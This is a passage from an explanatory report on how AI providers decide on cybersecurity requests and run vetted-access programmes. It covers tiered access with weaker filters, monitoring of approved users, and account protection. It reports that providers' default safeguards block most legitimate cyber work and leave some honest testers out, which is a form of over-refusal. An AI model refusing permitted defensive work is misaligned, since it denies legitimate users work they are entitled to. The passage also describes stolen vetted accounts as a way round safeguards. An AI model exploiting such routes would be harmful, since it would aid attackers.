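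*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes judging a request by what it would produce. A provider would consider how much the answer contributes to an attack, how much harm could follow, how much defenders would gain, how often legitimate users make such requests, and how technically complex the work is. This approach might have helped Hugging Face, since explaining a past attack gives an intruder very little. It can't distinguish a tester from a criminal who wants the same exploit, because that requires knowing who is asking.

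### Wider access for vetted professionals

Anthropic and OpenAI let security professionals apply for weaker filters. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (October 2026) says the safeguards on the company's generally available models "block most cyber work" and introduces three levels of access for vetted users. OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two levels above the standard one.

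| Level | Who can apply | What it involves |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Defense Access | Organisations, and individuals on a paid plan | The only level open to individuals |
| Anthropic: Red Team Access | Organisations | Stricter security requirements |
| Anthropic: Specialized Access | Organisations, which Anthropic reviews together with the US government | The level for members of its earlier restricted programme, Project Glasswing |
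| OpenAI: Daybreak Blue | Organisations, and adults on a paid plan | Fewer refusals for defensive work, but not on the newest models |
| OpenAI: Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on more models, including the newest, and access to models that specialise in security |

Even users at the Red level need further approval for GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI's strongest specialised model. OpenAI launched it on 5 November with stricter guardrails against misuse, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (2026). Google had taken a similar step in April 2025, when it offered an experimental security model, Sec-Gemini v1, to selected organisations for research.

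Approved users still face limits and monitoring. OpenAI forbids them to steal data, create or deploy malware, or run destructive or unauthorised tests. Anthropic generally requires them to let it keep their data to monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw their access.

Both companies have also tried to stop thieves from using vetted accounts. OpenAI requires vetted individual users to sign in with a physical security key. Anthropic's Defense Access users have until 15 December 2026 to stop using API keys, the kind of credential that ARTEX attackers were collecting. These are good measures because a stolen account with weaker filters would be much more valuable to a criminal than an ordinary one.

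The programmes leave some honest people out. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days, so a company that first applies during a break-in may not get an answer until after the intruder has stolen its data. Anthropic also considers an applicant's legal environment and is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or police. Freelance penetration testers can't apply for the Red level at either company, even though their job is to exploit flaws with permission. Many of them will presumably use open-weight models instead.

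Money is another obstacle, and both companies have promised help. In *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (September 2026), OpenAI committed $1 billion to subsidised access, training and support for people who protect essential services. In October, Anthropic (2026) announced a programme that brings its models and engineers to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks, and began offering free security scans to open-source projects. Defenders who get a free scan don't need to go through vetting, so scans may be the easiest help to extend to small organisations.

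It is too early to say how well vetting works. On their help pages, the two companies don't report how many applicants they have approved or rejected, or how many approved users they later caught misusing their access. Those numbers would show whether a provider can relax its filters for defenders without also relaxing them for attackers.
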